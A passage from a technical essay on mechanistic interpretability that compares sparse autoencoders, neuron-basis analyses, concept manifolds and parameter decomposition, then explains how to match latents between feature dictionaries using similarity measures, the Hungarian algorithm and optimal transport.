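James Bogen and James Woodward questioned the importance that both sides had given to observation reports. In *Saving the Phenomena* (1988), they distinguished data from phenomena. Data are records, such as individual thermometer readings, that depend on the particular instrument, sample and person involved. Phenomena are stable features of the world that researchers infer from data. For example, researchers infer that lead melts at about 327 °C rather than observing this directly. They take a series of readings, which vary, and estimate the true value using assumptions about error. A theory of metals should explain why lead melts at that temperature, but it isn't expected to explain why one of the readings was a fraction of a degree low.

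If that is right, theories do not have to be tested directly against observation sentences, and whether the inference from the data to the phenomenon is reliable matters more than whether theory influences what an observer sees. Researchers can often check that reliability without using the theory they want to test. For example, they can compare thermometers, purify the lead and repeat the measurement without taking a view on what holds the atoms of a metal together.

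Feyerabend wrote that evidence consists of facts "analyzed, modeled, and manufactured according to some theory". Bogen and Woodward could agree with nearly all of that, but they disagree with him about which theory. An observation language can be neutral even if it depends on some theory, as long as it is free of the theories in dispute. This is usually easy to achieve for narrow theories. But Feyerabend was concerned with universal theories, which also cover a thermometer and the person reading it, so there may be no outside theory to appeal to.

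Even in Feyerabend's main example, Brownian motion, both sides had a neutral way to state the data. Perrin measured how far a grain moved in a given time. Supporters of the strict second law and supporters of the kinetic theory could both read those distances off the microscope without agreeing about temperature, though only the kinetic theory gave a reason to collect them. Classical mechanics and relativity are a better case for Feyerabend, because the concepts of length and duration are themselves in dispute there.

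## What does each method assume before it looks?

Every method for making a feature dictionary starts from a decision about what counts as a part of the model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can return only directions, each with a rule for when it fires, and a neuron dictionary can contain only neurons. If a concept takes some other form inside the model, the dictionary will omit it or split it up, often without any sign of this. Feyerabend similarly argued that an instrument's readings have meaning only in light of a theory. With SAEs, researchers can at least write down the assumptions.

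### The shapes an SAE can find

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, did this for ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK. Let v be the encoder's list of raw scores, W a(x) + c, with one score for each latent. The designs differ in how they turn v into strengths, and Hindupur and colleagues showed that projection is the key step in all three. The encoder replaces a list with the closest one in a permitted set S:

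Π_S(v) = the list π in S with the smallest ‖π − v‖²

For ReLU, S contains every list without negative numbers. The closest such list to (3, −1, 2) is (3, 0, 2), which is what ReLU returns. For TopK, S contains only lists with no negative numbers and at most K positive ones, so with K = 1 the result for the same list is (3, 0, 0). JumpReLU combines ReLU with an on-off switch for each latent, and the switch is a projection onto lists of zeros and ones.

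Training therefore involves two nested problems. The outer problem is to find directions and strengths that rebuild the activations with few active latents. The inner problem limits the strengths to those the projection can produce. If two SAEs permit different sets of strengths, training searches among different solutions for each, even on the same activations.

Hindupur and colleagues borrowed the term "receptive field" from neuroscience. A latent's receptive field is the set of activations on which it fires. For a latent to stand for one concept, its receptive field has to match the region where that concept's activations lie.

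A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires when a weighted sum passes a cutoff, so its receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. It can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others (linear separability). A TopK latent must also be among the K highest-scoring latents, so its receptive field is made of pyramid-shaped wedges, which suit concepts that differ in angle. But K is the same for every input, so a TopK SAE works well only if all concepts need about the same number of latents.

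Suppose a model stores temperature along a line, with cold near −3, mild near 0 and hot near 3. A single ReLU latent can fire on hot alone or on cold alone, but if it fires on mild, it must also fire on hot or cold. Two latents together can pick out mild if one fires above −1 and the other below 1, because both fire only on mild.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved the general version in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. Their conditions use the convex hull of a set of activations, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. A single ReLU latent can isolate a concept only if the hull of the concept's activations doesn't overlap the hull of all other activations. Several latents firing together can isolate it if the concept's hull contains none of the other activations. A concept that forms a ring around another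 meets neither condition. The theorems cover which latents could exist, but training may not find them.

Combinations could also let a dictionary express many more concepts. A hundred latents can express at most 100 concepts if each is used alone, but up to 5,050 if pairs count too. Translating a dictionary one latent at a time leaves out all the pairs.

### Testing the assumptions

Hindupur and colleagues tested their analysis on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. In one experiment, each concept was a cluster of points on a plane, and some clusters near the origin were not linearly separable from the rest. They gave each latent an F1 score, which reaches 1 only if the latent fires on all of a concept's points and no others. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached 1 on a separable cluster but never passed 0.5 on an inseparable one. TopK latents did somewhat poorly on both.

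Another experiment tested SAEs on concepts of different complexity. It used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, which varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. A TopK SAE explained 80 per cent of the variation in a cluster only if K was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. The simplest cluster needed a K of about 8, which was far too small for the most complex one. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more latents on the complex clusters and explained over 80 per cent of the variation in nearly all of them.

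Hindupur and colleagues then built an SAE, called SpaDE, to handle both difficulties. Its encoder measures the squared distance from the activation to each learned point, makes those distances negative, and finds the nearest list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Any number of latents can share that total. SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 on both the separable and the inseparable cluster. It also did best on a vision model shown ten kinds of image and on a small language model trained on an artificial grammar. On the language model, its top latents matched the parts of speech exactly.

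SpaDE also makes an assumption, that concepts lie some distance apart, and it split one of the test clusters in two. Hindupur and colleagues do not present it as the best SAE for every purpose. They built their artificial data to violate the older designs' assumptions, so the experiments show that an SAE can miss a concept when its assumptions are violated, but not how many concepts the published Llama dictionaries miss. Llama Scope involves two assumptions, because its latents learned their directions under TopK's and now fire under JumpReLU's.

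### Concepts that curve

The usual argument for SAEs depends on the linear representation hypothesis, under which each concept corresponds to one direction and the strength along that direction shows how much of the concept is present. This is hard to apply to the days of the week because they form a cycle. If they were placed in order from Monday to Sunday along a single direction, Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends even though they are adjacent in the week.

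*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B for sentences that differed only in one value, such as the day, year, temperature or colour. The activations lay along smooth curves and surfaces, which the paper calls manifolds, with similar values close together. The researchers then moved activations step by step from the typical position for one value to that for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday. The model's output probabilities changed smoothly, so the curve affects what the model does.

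They describe an activation as a sum of points, each on one of a few manifolds:

x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

Here mᵢ is a position on manifold i, such as "Wednesday", and fᵢ(mᵢ) is the vector for that position. If every manifold is a straight ray, the formula reduces to the familiar model in which each feature is a direction with a strength.

An SAE can rebuild a circle in more than one way. If the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around it, three directions 120 degrees apart are enough to rebuild every day with non-negative strengths, but then Wednesday is a mixture and no latent stands for a day. Another SAE could have seven latents, one per day. Bhalla and colleagues call the compact solution "capture" and the one with local latents "tiling". They also describe "dilution", a messier form of tiling in which many overlapping latents jointly represent the circle.

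To find out which of these happens in practice, they trained SAEs of five designs on 500 million tokens and analysed only those that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. On average, rebuilding a manifold took well over as many latents as it has dimensions, so they concluded that current SAEs dilute. For calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that fired on every tenth year, following the last digit, and others that carried information about the decade. For days of the week, TopK SAEs divided the surrounding space by angle, while SAEs with an L1 penalty divided it by flat boundaries, as Hindupur and colleagues' analysis would predict.

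This is a problem for translation, because two dictionaries can divide the same curve in different places and both reconstruct it well. Their latents would not match one to one, although the groups of latents that represent the curve might. Bhalla and colleagues compared ways of finding which latents belong to the same manifold, using three latents from each of three manifolds. Similarity between decoder directions failed to recover the groups, but statistics on which latents fire together did much better.

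One of those statistics comes from the Ising model, a physics model of magnets. It estimates how strongly two latents promote or suppress each other after removing the influence of all the others. Applied to a whole SAE, it recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, along with a manifold nobody had looked for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. A test with nine latents is small, and Bhalla and colleagues describe the approach as a workaround until someone designs a tool to find manifolds directly.

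### Superposition and the case against neurons

SAEs are popular largely because of the superposition hypothesis, which says that networks store features in overlapping directions. If this is right, examining individual neurons won't isolate the features, because each neuron takes part in many of them.

A pentagon shows how superposition could work. A model can store five features in only two numbers by pointing their directions at the corners of a regular pentagon. A feature's reading is how far the stored vector extends along its direction. If one feature is present with strength 1, it reads 1, its two neighbours read 0.31, and the other two read −0.81. A cutoff at 0.5 removes the false readings. But if two features that are not neighbours occur together, both at strength 1, each reads only 0.19, while the absent feature between them reads 0.62. The scheme therefore works only if features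 rarely occur at the same time.

Researchers at Anthropic tested the idea of superposition in 2022 with very small networks. Scott Alexander's blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes one case, in which a network had to represent 400 features with only 30 neurons. When features were common, the network represented about 30 of them and dropped the rest. When features were rare, it used superposition to represent more of them, in regular arrangements such as pairs of opposites and pentagons.

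The evidence from full-sized models is less direct and consists mostly of neurons that respond to apparently unrelated things, like the neuron in an image model that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project from the same year counted only about 1.7 per cent of neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Superposition would explain these results, but so would poor tools or badly trained networks.

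### How few neurons are enough?

During 2026, several teams argued that researchers had abandoned neurons too early. In models like Llama 3.1 8B, a neuron computes two weighted sums of the incoming activation x, the gate g · x and the up value u · x. Its strength is

a(x) = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where SiLU is a smooth function that stays near zero for clearly negative inputs. The neuron then adds a(x) times one fixed vector to the residual stream. A neuron dictionary needs no training and has no reconstruction error, because its entries are the model's own parts.

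Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many neurons it takes to produce one behaviour, the agreement between a subject and its verb. They gave Llama 3.1 8B unfinished sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars" and measured how strongly the model preferred "have" to "has". Next they estimated each neuron's contribution to that preference, kept the neurons with the highest estimates, and set all the others to their average values. The neurons that remain form a circuit, and its faithfulness is the share of the original preference that survives:

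faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

M is the whole model, C is the circuit, ∅ is the model with every neuron set to its average, and m is the preference. If the preference is 4 for the whole model, 3.8 for the circuit and 0 for the averaged model, the faithfulness is 0.95. Arora and colleagues also checked that the preference disappears when they set the circuit's neurons to their averages and leave the rest of the model alone.

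About 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both measures, averaged over four types of sentence. Circuits built from Llama Scope latents were no smaller for the same faithfulness. Arora and colleagues think neurons had a poor reputation partly because previous comparisons used the MLP's output instead of the neurons themselves. Circuits built from that output had to be about a hundred times larger. Estimating contributions more accurately closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

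Arora and colleagues then asked the Instruct model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which takes two steps to answer. They found 257 neurons with high contributions, picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups with names such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Anthropic researchers had earlier found the same six categories in another model, using a kind of transcoder. The agreement is encouraging for translation, but it is limited evidence because people chose the 23 neurons by hand from their descriptions. Intervening on the groups gave firmer evidence. Changing the strengths of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way, and suppressing "Texas" produced the capitals of other states.

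*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, Goodfire, 2026) measures sparsity across ordinary text, not just in one task. It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many separate MLPs, called experts. For each token, the researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero. This raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent.

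The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) objected in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that this number came from a single model. The post reports tests on 23 open models, each allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also grew with size in the Qwen3, OLMo and Granite families, though only by a factor of 1.4 in Granite.

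The post also finds that the experts' neurons look unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's grouping with ordinary statistical clustering, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from sorting the tokens first. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire used, but the post does recalculate that model's sparsity. Goodfire had not altered a shared expert that processes every token. When that expert's neurons are counted, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons, not 7.8 per cent.

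These results limit how much sparsity can help a reader. A few hundred neurons may account for one grammatical choice, but no one can read through 286,000 neurons to explain a single token. The results don't show that single neurons are hard to understand, and larger models may simply use more facts at once.

### Does a neuron do one thing?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the early examples. Cammarata had helped find the best known of these, a car feature in the image model InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. On a second look, nothing later in the network uses that combination of neurons, as some later part would have to if the network had stored the car there.

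Cammarata then retrained versions of the model with modern improvements. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer made sense, but 99 to 100 per cent did in the new version, which had the same size and training data. The essay also compares versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller ones covered broader concepts, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car. The superposition hypothesis predicts that smaller networks should instead combine more unrelated features, since they have less room. This is the essay's best argument because it tests that prediction.

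In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative strengths separately and calls them its poles. In preliminary audits, roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how many weak firings are included and on what counts as a single thing. For example, one neuron responded at first to "iy", then later in training to "diy" as well, and finally to "do it yourself". Cammarata treats this as one job with offshoots, but a stricter rater might count two. The difference between these estimates and the low scores of 2023 therefore cannot be attributed to changes in the models alone.

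Zhang and colleagues suggest treating the set of inputs on which a neuron fires as a concept, whether or not people have a word for it. In their framework, a neuron is polysemantic only relative to a human vocabulary.

Tigges and colleagues judged neurons mainly by the computations they take part in, and only secondarily by how similar the texts that activate them are. They traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the resulting patterns into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. AI agents then described the neurons, and a judge model used the descriptions to distinguish passages on which a neuron fires from random text, with 95 per cent accuracy. The researchers also removed neurons and substituted firing strengths simulated from the descriptions. For strong firings, this undid 73 per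 cent of the damage it could have repaired.

The 95 per cent is not comparable with the median detection score of 0.74 that Paulo and colleagues found for SAE latents, because the models and texts differ and they deliberately included weak firings. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their firing strength is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that stronger firings are also easier to describe. They accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

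In a project in Anthropic's Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons output as well as what activates them. Their paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examines three standard objections to using neurons for interpretability. They read a neuron's output vector with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates the concepts a vector represents from how small changes at one layer affect the model's later output. They tested their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

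The first objection is that one neuron fires on unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of sampled cases. A neuron can fire in very different contexts and still contribute the same thing each time. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds "John" both for a password-cracking program and for a Gospel writer. A rater who looked only at the inputs would call that neuron polysemantic.

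The second objection is that the model's way of representing concepts changes from layer to layer, so neurons in different layers cannot be compared. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If this holds up, dictionaries from different sites will be easier to compare.

The remaining objection is that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact, so a reader can still follow how the model recalls it.

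The 1 per cent figure depends on the J-lens being right about what a vector contributes. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the lens averages estimates from many positions in texts, some of them noisy enough to corrupt the average, and they built a corrected version. The figure is also narrower than Cammarata's 90 per cent, since it covers what a neuron adds on one occasion, not the whole range of its uses.

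In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did.

All of this evidence comes from particular texts. testingthewaters (2026), another pseudonymous critic, points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that people want interpretability mainly for unexpected behaviour, and asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used. The critic proposes tests on gibberish, jailbreak prompts, tokens known to make models malfunction, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. A description that predicts a neuron's behaviour on web text might fail on any of these. No one has yet reported the results of such tests.

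Even if neurons are as clear as their advocates believe, a neuron dictionary has no entries for what the attention components do, because it covers only the MLPs. It would also list the neurons that help represent a circle of weekdays, but not the circle itself. Three researchers co-wrote both Goodfire's neuron paper and the paper on manifolds, so they presumably see no conflict between the two approaches.

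### Parts of the weights

Activations exist only while the model is processing a text, but its weights stay the same and determine what it does with every input. Parameter decomposition takes parts of the weights as its units. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the approach in a January 2025 paper, *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. It writes the full set of weights θ as a sum:

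θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

Each piece P has as many numbers as θ, though most of them may be zero. The pieces are trained so that they add up to the original weights, the model needs as few of them as possible for any one input, and each piece is simple. Roughly, a simple piece reads from and writes to only a few directions in the activations.

Later in 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey published a version that is easier to train, called stochastic parameter decomposition. It splits each weight matrix into pieces of the simplest possible kind:

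W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ

Piece c measures how much of the direction v_c is present in its input and adds that amount of the direction u_c to the output. A small extra network estimates how important each piece is for the current input, as a number g between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each piece by

g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1, and penalises any change in the model's output. A piece with g = 1 always stays whole. A piece with g = 0 can shrink by any amount, so the penalty stays low only if the model really doesn't need it. A second penalty keeps the importance values low.

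In these papers, the researchers tested both versions on small networks whose mechanisms they already knew, and checked whether the pieces matched those mechanisms. Parameter decomposition assumes that a model uses only a few simple mechanisms at a time, but it doesn't require each concept to have its own direction. A piece that handles several directions together could in principle handle the whole circle of weekdays, although the version with the simplest pieces would need a group of them.

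Each entry in a dictionary of weight pieces describes an operation, while an SAE latent describes something present in the activation, so translating between them is awkward. A latent for delayed events might correspond to one weight piece that detects delays and several others that use that information. The most natural way to compare the two is by their effects, because a researcher can remove either a latent or a weight piece and see how the output changes.

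Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, also work from the weights, but they start from single neurons and never run the model on any text. Their method, ROTATE, converts a neuron's weights into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. In neurons with one coherent concept, a few tokens tend to have extreme scores while the rest stay near the middle, a pattern known as high kurtosis. ROTATE searches for rotations of the weights that bring out this pattern. It presumably does less well on concepts without characteristic words, such as a position in a list.

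The table compares these methods but leaves out natural language autoencoders, which describe a whole activation in a passage of text and so have no fixed list of units.

| Method | Unit | Assumption about concepts | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU or JumpReLU SAE | A direction with its own cutoff for firing | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest | Accurate reconstruction with few active latents |
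| TopK SAE | A direction that competes with others to fire | Concepts differ in angle and need equal numbers of latents | Accurate reconstruction with K active latents |
| SpaDE | A prototype point with a direction | Concepts lie some distance apart | Reconstruction, and F1 on known concepts |
| Manifold analysis | A group of latents | A concept's values lie along a curve or surface | How few latents rebuild the manifold |
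| Neuron basis | A hidden unit, or one sign of it | A neuron's strong firings serve one or a few functions | Circuit faithfulness, loss after removing weak firings, accuracy of descriptions |
| ROTATE | A direction recovered from one neuron's weights | A coherent concept stands out in a few vocabulary tokens | High kurtosis of the token scores |
| Parameter decomposition | A piece of the weights | Each input needs only a few simple mechanisms | Pieces add up to the weights, and removing unneeded ones leaves the output unchanged |

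## How can two dictionaries be matched without reading their labels?

The latents in a dictionary have no natural order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that shuffling an SAE's latents leaves its content unchanged, although the weights may then look very different. Comparing two dictionaries therefore requires a measure of how similar two latents are and a rule for pairing them.

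The choice of measure can greatly change how many latents match. Suvorikova and colleagues compared five small SAEs that differed only in their seeds, and found that about 1 per cent of latents had a close match by direction and about 30 per cent had one by firing pattern.

### Three measures of similarity

Suppose latent j belongs to dictionary A, latent k belongs to dictionary B, and both dictionaries describe the same site. To compare directions, Suvorikova and colleagues scale every decoder direction to length 1 and take the cosine of the angle between the two:

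s_dir(j, k) = dⱼ · dₖ

The result is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

The measure for firing patterns needs a body of text. E[…] stands for the average over all its tokens:

s_fire(j, k) = E[hⱼ hₖ] / √(E[hⱼ²] × E[hₖ²])

The product hⱼhₖ is above zero only where both latents fire. Suppose latent j has strengths 2, 0, 1, 0 on four tokens, and latent k has strengths 2, 0, 0, 1. The products add up to 4 and each set of squares adds up to 5, so the similarity is 4/5 = 0.8. Firing strengths are never negative, so the similarity ranges from 0 to 1. Calculating it doesn't require knowing what either latent means, much as Feyerabend's psychologist could record when people accept a sentence without understanding the sentence himself.

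For effects, let F be the rest of the model, which turns an activation into scores for the next token. Removing latent j's contribution changes those scores by

eⱼ(x) = F(a(x) − hⱼ(x)dⱼ) − F(a(x))

s_eff(j, k) = E[eⱼ · eₖ] / √(E‖eⱼ‖² × E‖eₖ‖²)

All three measures are cosines, so the same formula turns any of them into a cost, which is 0 for a perfect match:

cost = 2(1 − similarity)

A small example proves the earlier result that two latents can have the same direction yet never fire together. Let g be a vector of length 1, and suppose every activation is either g or 3g. Latent j fires only on g, adding g with strength 1. Latent k fires only on 3g, adding g with strength 3. Together they rebuild every activation exactly. Their direction similarity is 1, but their firing similarity is 0 because they never fire on the same activation. Two dictionaries that each consist of this pair are identical,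 but someone matching them by direction could pair j in one with k in the other and see no sign of a mistake.

In the opposite case, every activation is some multiple z of g₁ + g₂, where g₁ and g₂ are vectors at right angles. Latent j adds zg₁ and latent k adds zg₂, so the reconstruction is again perfect. The two latents always fire together and with equal strength, so their firing similarity is 1, but their direction similarity is 0 because g₁ and g₂ are at right angles.

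*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a milder version of this problem in trained SAEs. A TopK SAE can learn a latent whose decoder direction is exactly right but which almost never fires, because other latents nearly always outrank it.

Effects depend on both of the other properties. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the activation into a change in the output. If J is the same for every input, Suvorikova and colleagues show that, for small removals,

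s_eff(j, k) = s_fire(j, k) × cos(Jdⱼ, Jdₖ)

Effect similarity therefore can't exceed firing similarity. Two latents that never fire together, such as the earlier pair for delayed trains and delayed flights, get an effect similarity of 0 even if each pushes the model towards the same words when it fires. A low score can mean that two latents have different effects, or that they have the same effect but fire on different inputs.

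The matrix J can also change the angle between two directions. If u and v have length 1 and are at right angles, then u + 0.1v and u − 0.1v have a cosine of 0.98, and most researchers would call them a match. But if only v influences the output, latents with these directions have exactly opposite effects. In a real language model J varies from input to input, and Suvorikova and colleagues give limits on the resulting error in the simple formula.

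Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, tested how well cosine similarity between decoder directions predicts causal effects in Pythia-160M, a small open model. They looked for cases where a latent in the residual stream and a latent in the next MLP's output jointly drive a latent in the residual stream one layer later. In 38,125 combinations, removing the MLP latent's contribution changed the later latent by at least two standard deviations. In 88.0 per cent of these, neither of the earlier latents had a cosine of 0.7 or more with the later one. Strong effects were still more common when the MLP latent did reach 0.7, occurring in 70.2 per cent of those combinations compared with 14.5 per cent overall. The study examined causes across layers rather than matches between two dictionaries for one site, but its results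 suggest that a low cosine is poor evidence that two latents are unrelated.

### Rules for choosing partners

Suppose each dictionary has just two latents, with these similarities:

| | B₁ | B₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A₂ | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The simplest rule is nearest neighbour, which matches each latent in A to the most similar latent in B. Here A₁ and A₂ are both matched to B₁, and B₂ is left unmatched. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies this rule to decoder directions and counts a latent as found again if its similarity to its best match is at least 0.7.

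The result of nearest-neighbour matching can depend on which dictionary comes first, and the method favours large dictionaries. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) gives an example with two small networks, X and Y, whose units have nothing in common, and a larger network, Z, that contains units like those of both. The nearest-neighbour score is 0 between X and Y, but each of them scores a perfect 1 against Z. A dictionary can therefore look similar to many others just because it has many latents.

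A one-to-one rule lets each latent have only one partner. *Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) matched latents between SAEs for two different models by repeatedly taking the most similar pair still available. In the table, this method pairs A₁ with B₁ (0.9), which leaves A₂ with B₂ (0.1), for a total of 1.0. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the assignment with the highest total, which pairs A₁ with B₂ and A₂ with B₁, for a total of 1.6. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of latents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) reports that it took a few hours on an ordinary multi-core processor with 65,536 latents per dictionary.

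When two dictionaries are the same size, the Hungarian algorithm gives every latent a partner, even if the match is poor. Paulo and Belrose therefore ran it twice, once on decoder directions and once on encoder directions, which are the rows of W that help determine when latents fire. They counted a latent as shared only if both runs chose the same partner and both cosines reached 0.7. Agreement alone would not be enough, because both runs can choose the same partner even when its cosines are only moderate, as Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) show in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*.

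Paulo and Belrose also found that the Hungarian algorithm usually matched latents to their nearest neighbours, so the choice of rule made little difference. But they compared SAEs of the same size, and the rules' results can differ most when one dictionary is much larger than the other.

Song and colleagues turn the one-to-one assignment into a single score, the Pairwise Dictionary Mean Correlation Coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries with n latents each,

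PW-MCC = (1/n) × the highest total of |dⱼ · dₖ| that any one-to-one pairing can reach

If the numbers in the table are cosines of decoder directions, the score is 1.6/2 = 0.8. A score of 1 means the dictionaries contain the same directions, apart from order, length and sign. Song and colleagues want researchers to report PW-MCC for new SAE designs, along with reconstruction and sparsity.

The score uses the absolute value of the cosine, so a cosine of −1 counts as a perfect match. That makes sense when strengths can be negative, but it is questionable for SAEs. Their strengths are never negative, so a latent with direction d and a latent with direction −d always push the activation opposite ways. The score is also an average, so a value of 0.8 could mean that every latent has a fairly good partner, or that four-fifths have perfect partners and the rest have none.

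Song and colleagues tested PW-MCC on artificial data with a known list of features. When they gave an SAE 160 latents for 80 features, its directions matched the true ones with a score of 0.95, but separate runs matched each other at only 0.77. Several latents could match the same feature equally well, and different runs learned different ones. Two dictionaries can therefore have a low PW-MCC even when both have found every feature. When the SAE had too few latents, 80 for 800 features, the score against the true features fell to 0.75 and the score between runs fell to 0.60.

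### Splitting

One-to-one rules have particular trouble with feature splitting, in which a latent in one dictionary corresponds to several narrower ones in another. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into separate latents for commas, periods and question marks.

Suppose dictionary A has a latent that fires on all plural nouns, while dictionary B has two latents with the same direction, one for regular plurals such as "cars" and one for irregular plurals such as "mice". Each of B's latents fires as strongly on its nouns as A's latent does. A latent's energy is its mean squared strength, E[h²]. Suppose A's latent has an energy of 1, with 0.64 coming from regular plurals and 0.36 from irregular ones.

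The direction similarity is 1 for both pairs. For firing, the product of the plural latent's strength and the regular latent's strength is just the square of the latter, so its average is 0.64:

s_fire(plural, regular) = 0.64 / √(1 × 0.64) = 0.8

s_fire(plural, irregular) = 0.36 / √(1 × 0.36) = 0.6

B's two latents together preserve everything in A's plural latent, because their strengths add up to its strength at every token. However, a one-to-one rule pairs the plural latent with B's regular one and leaves out the irregular one, along with 36 per cent of the energy. If A has a spare latent, such as one for semicolons, the algorithm pairs it with the irregular latent at a similarity near 0, which looks like a real difference between the dictionaries.

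Matching by direction hides the problem. Both cosines are 1, so the algorithm could choose either partner. For dictionaries of unequal size, Song and colleagues' formula divides by the number of latents in the smaller one, so the score here would be 1 even though the irregular latent is left out. A cutoff of 0.7 on firing similarity would accept the regular latent and reject the irregular one, though both are equally faithful parts of the original.

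### Matching by transport

Optimal transport avoids this by letting a latent have several partners. Khosla and Williams explain it with warehouses. Each sending warehouse must ship all its stock, each receiving warehouse must end up with exactly the amount it needs, and each route has a cost per unit. The best plan meets these conditions at the lowest total cost. If both sides have the same number of warehouses and each warehouse sends or receives the same amount, the best plan normally pairs them one to one, so the Hungarian assignment is a special case.

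Khosla and Williams give every unit in a network the same amount of stock. Suvorikova and colleagues instead give each latent an amount in proportion to its energy, so that latents that fire often and strongly count for more. Let aⱼ be latent j's share of the total energy in A, and bₖ latent k's share in B. The plan sends an amount Pⱼₖ from j to k. What leaves j must add up to aⱼ, and what reaches k must add up to bₖ. The total cost is

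D = sum over all pairs of Pⱼₖ × costⱼₖ

In the example of the plurals, only one plan is possible:

| B's latent | Firing similarity | Cost, 2(1 − similarity) | Amount sent | Amount × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular plurals | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.256 |
| Irregular plurals | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.288 |
| Total | | | 1 | 0.544 |

The amounts sent describe the split correctly, but the total cost is harder to interpret because each pair is still compared separately. If B had divided the plural latent into a hundred latents of equal energy, each would have a firing similarity of only 0.1, and the total cost would be 1.8 out of a possible 2, even though the hundred latents would still add up exactly to the original. So a high transport cost doesn't show that translation is impossible, and a reader has to look at the plan as well.

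Suvorikova and colleagues also add a penalty, with weight ε, for plans that concentrate each latent's energy on few partners. The penalty makes the plan change smoothly with the data, which they need for their confidence intervals, but it assigns some of each latent's energy to partners that match it poorly.

Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, instead use transport to compare the two latents in each pair. They represent each latent by the activations on which it fires most strongly, then calculate how far one latent's set of activations would have to move to match the other's. They can compare latents from different layers, whose directions aren't comparable, by looking up the activations for the same tokens at a single layer. They still choose each latent's partner by nearest neighbour, so several latents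 can share a partner.

### Absorption

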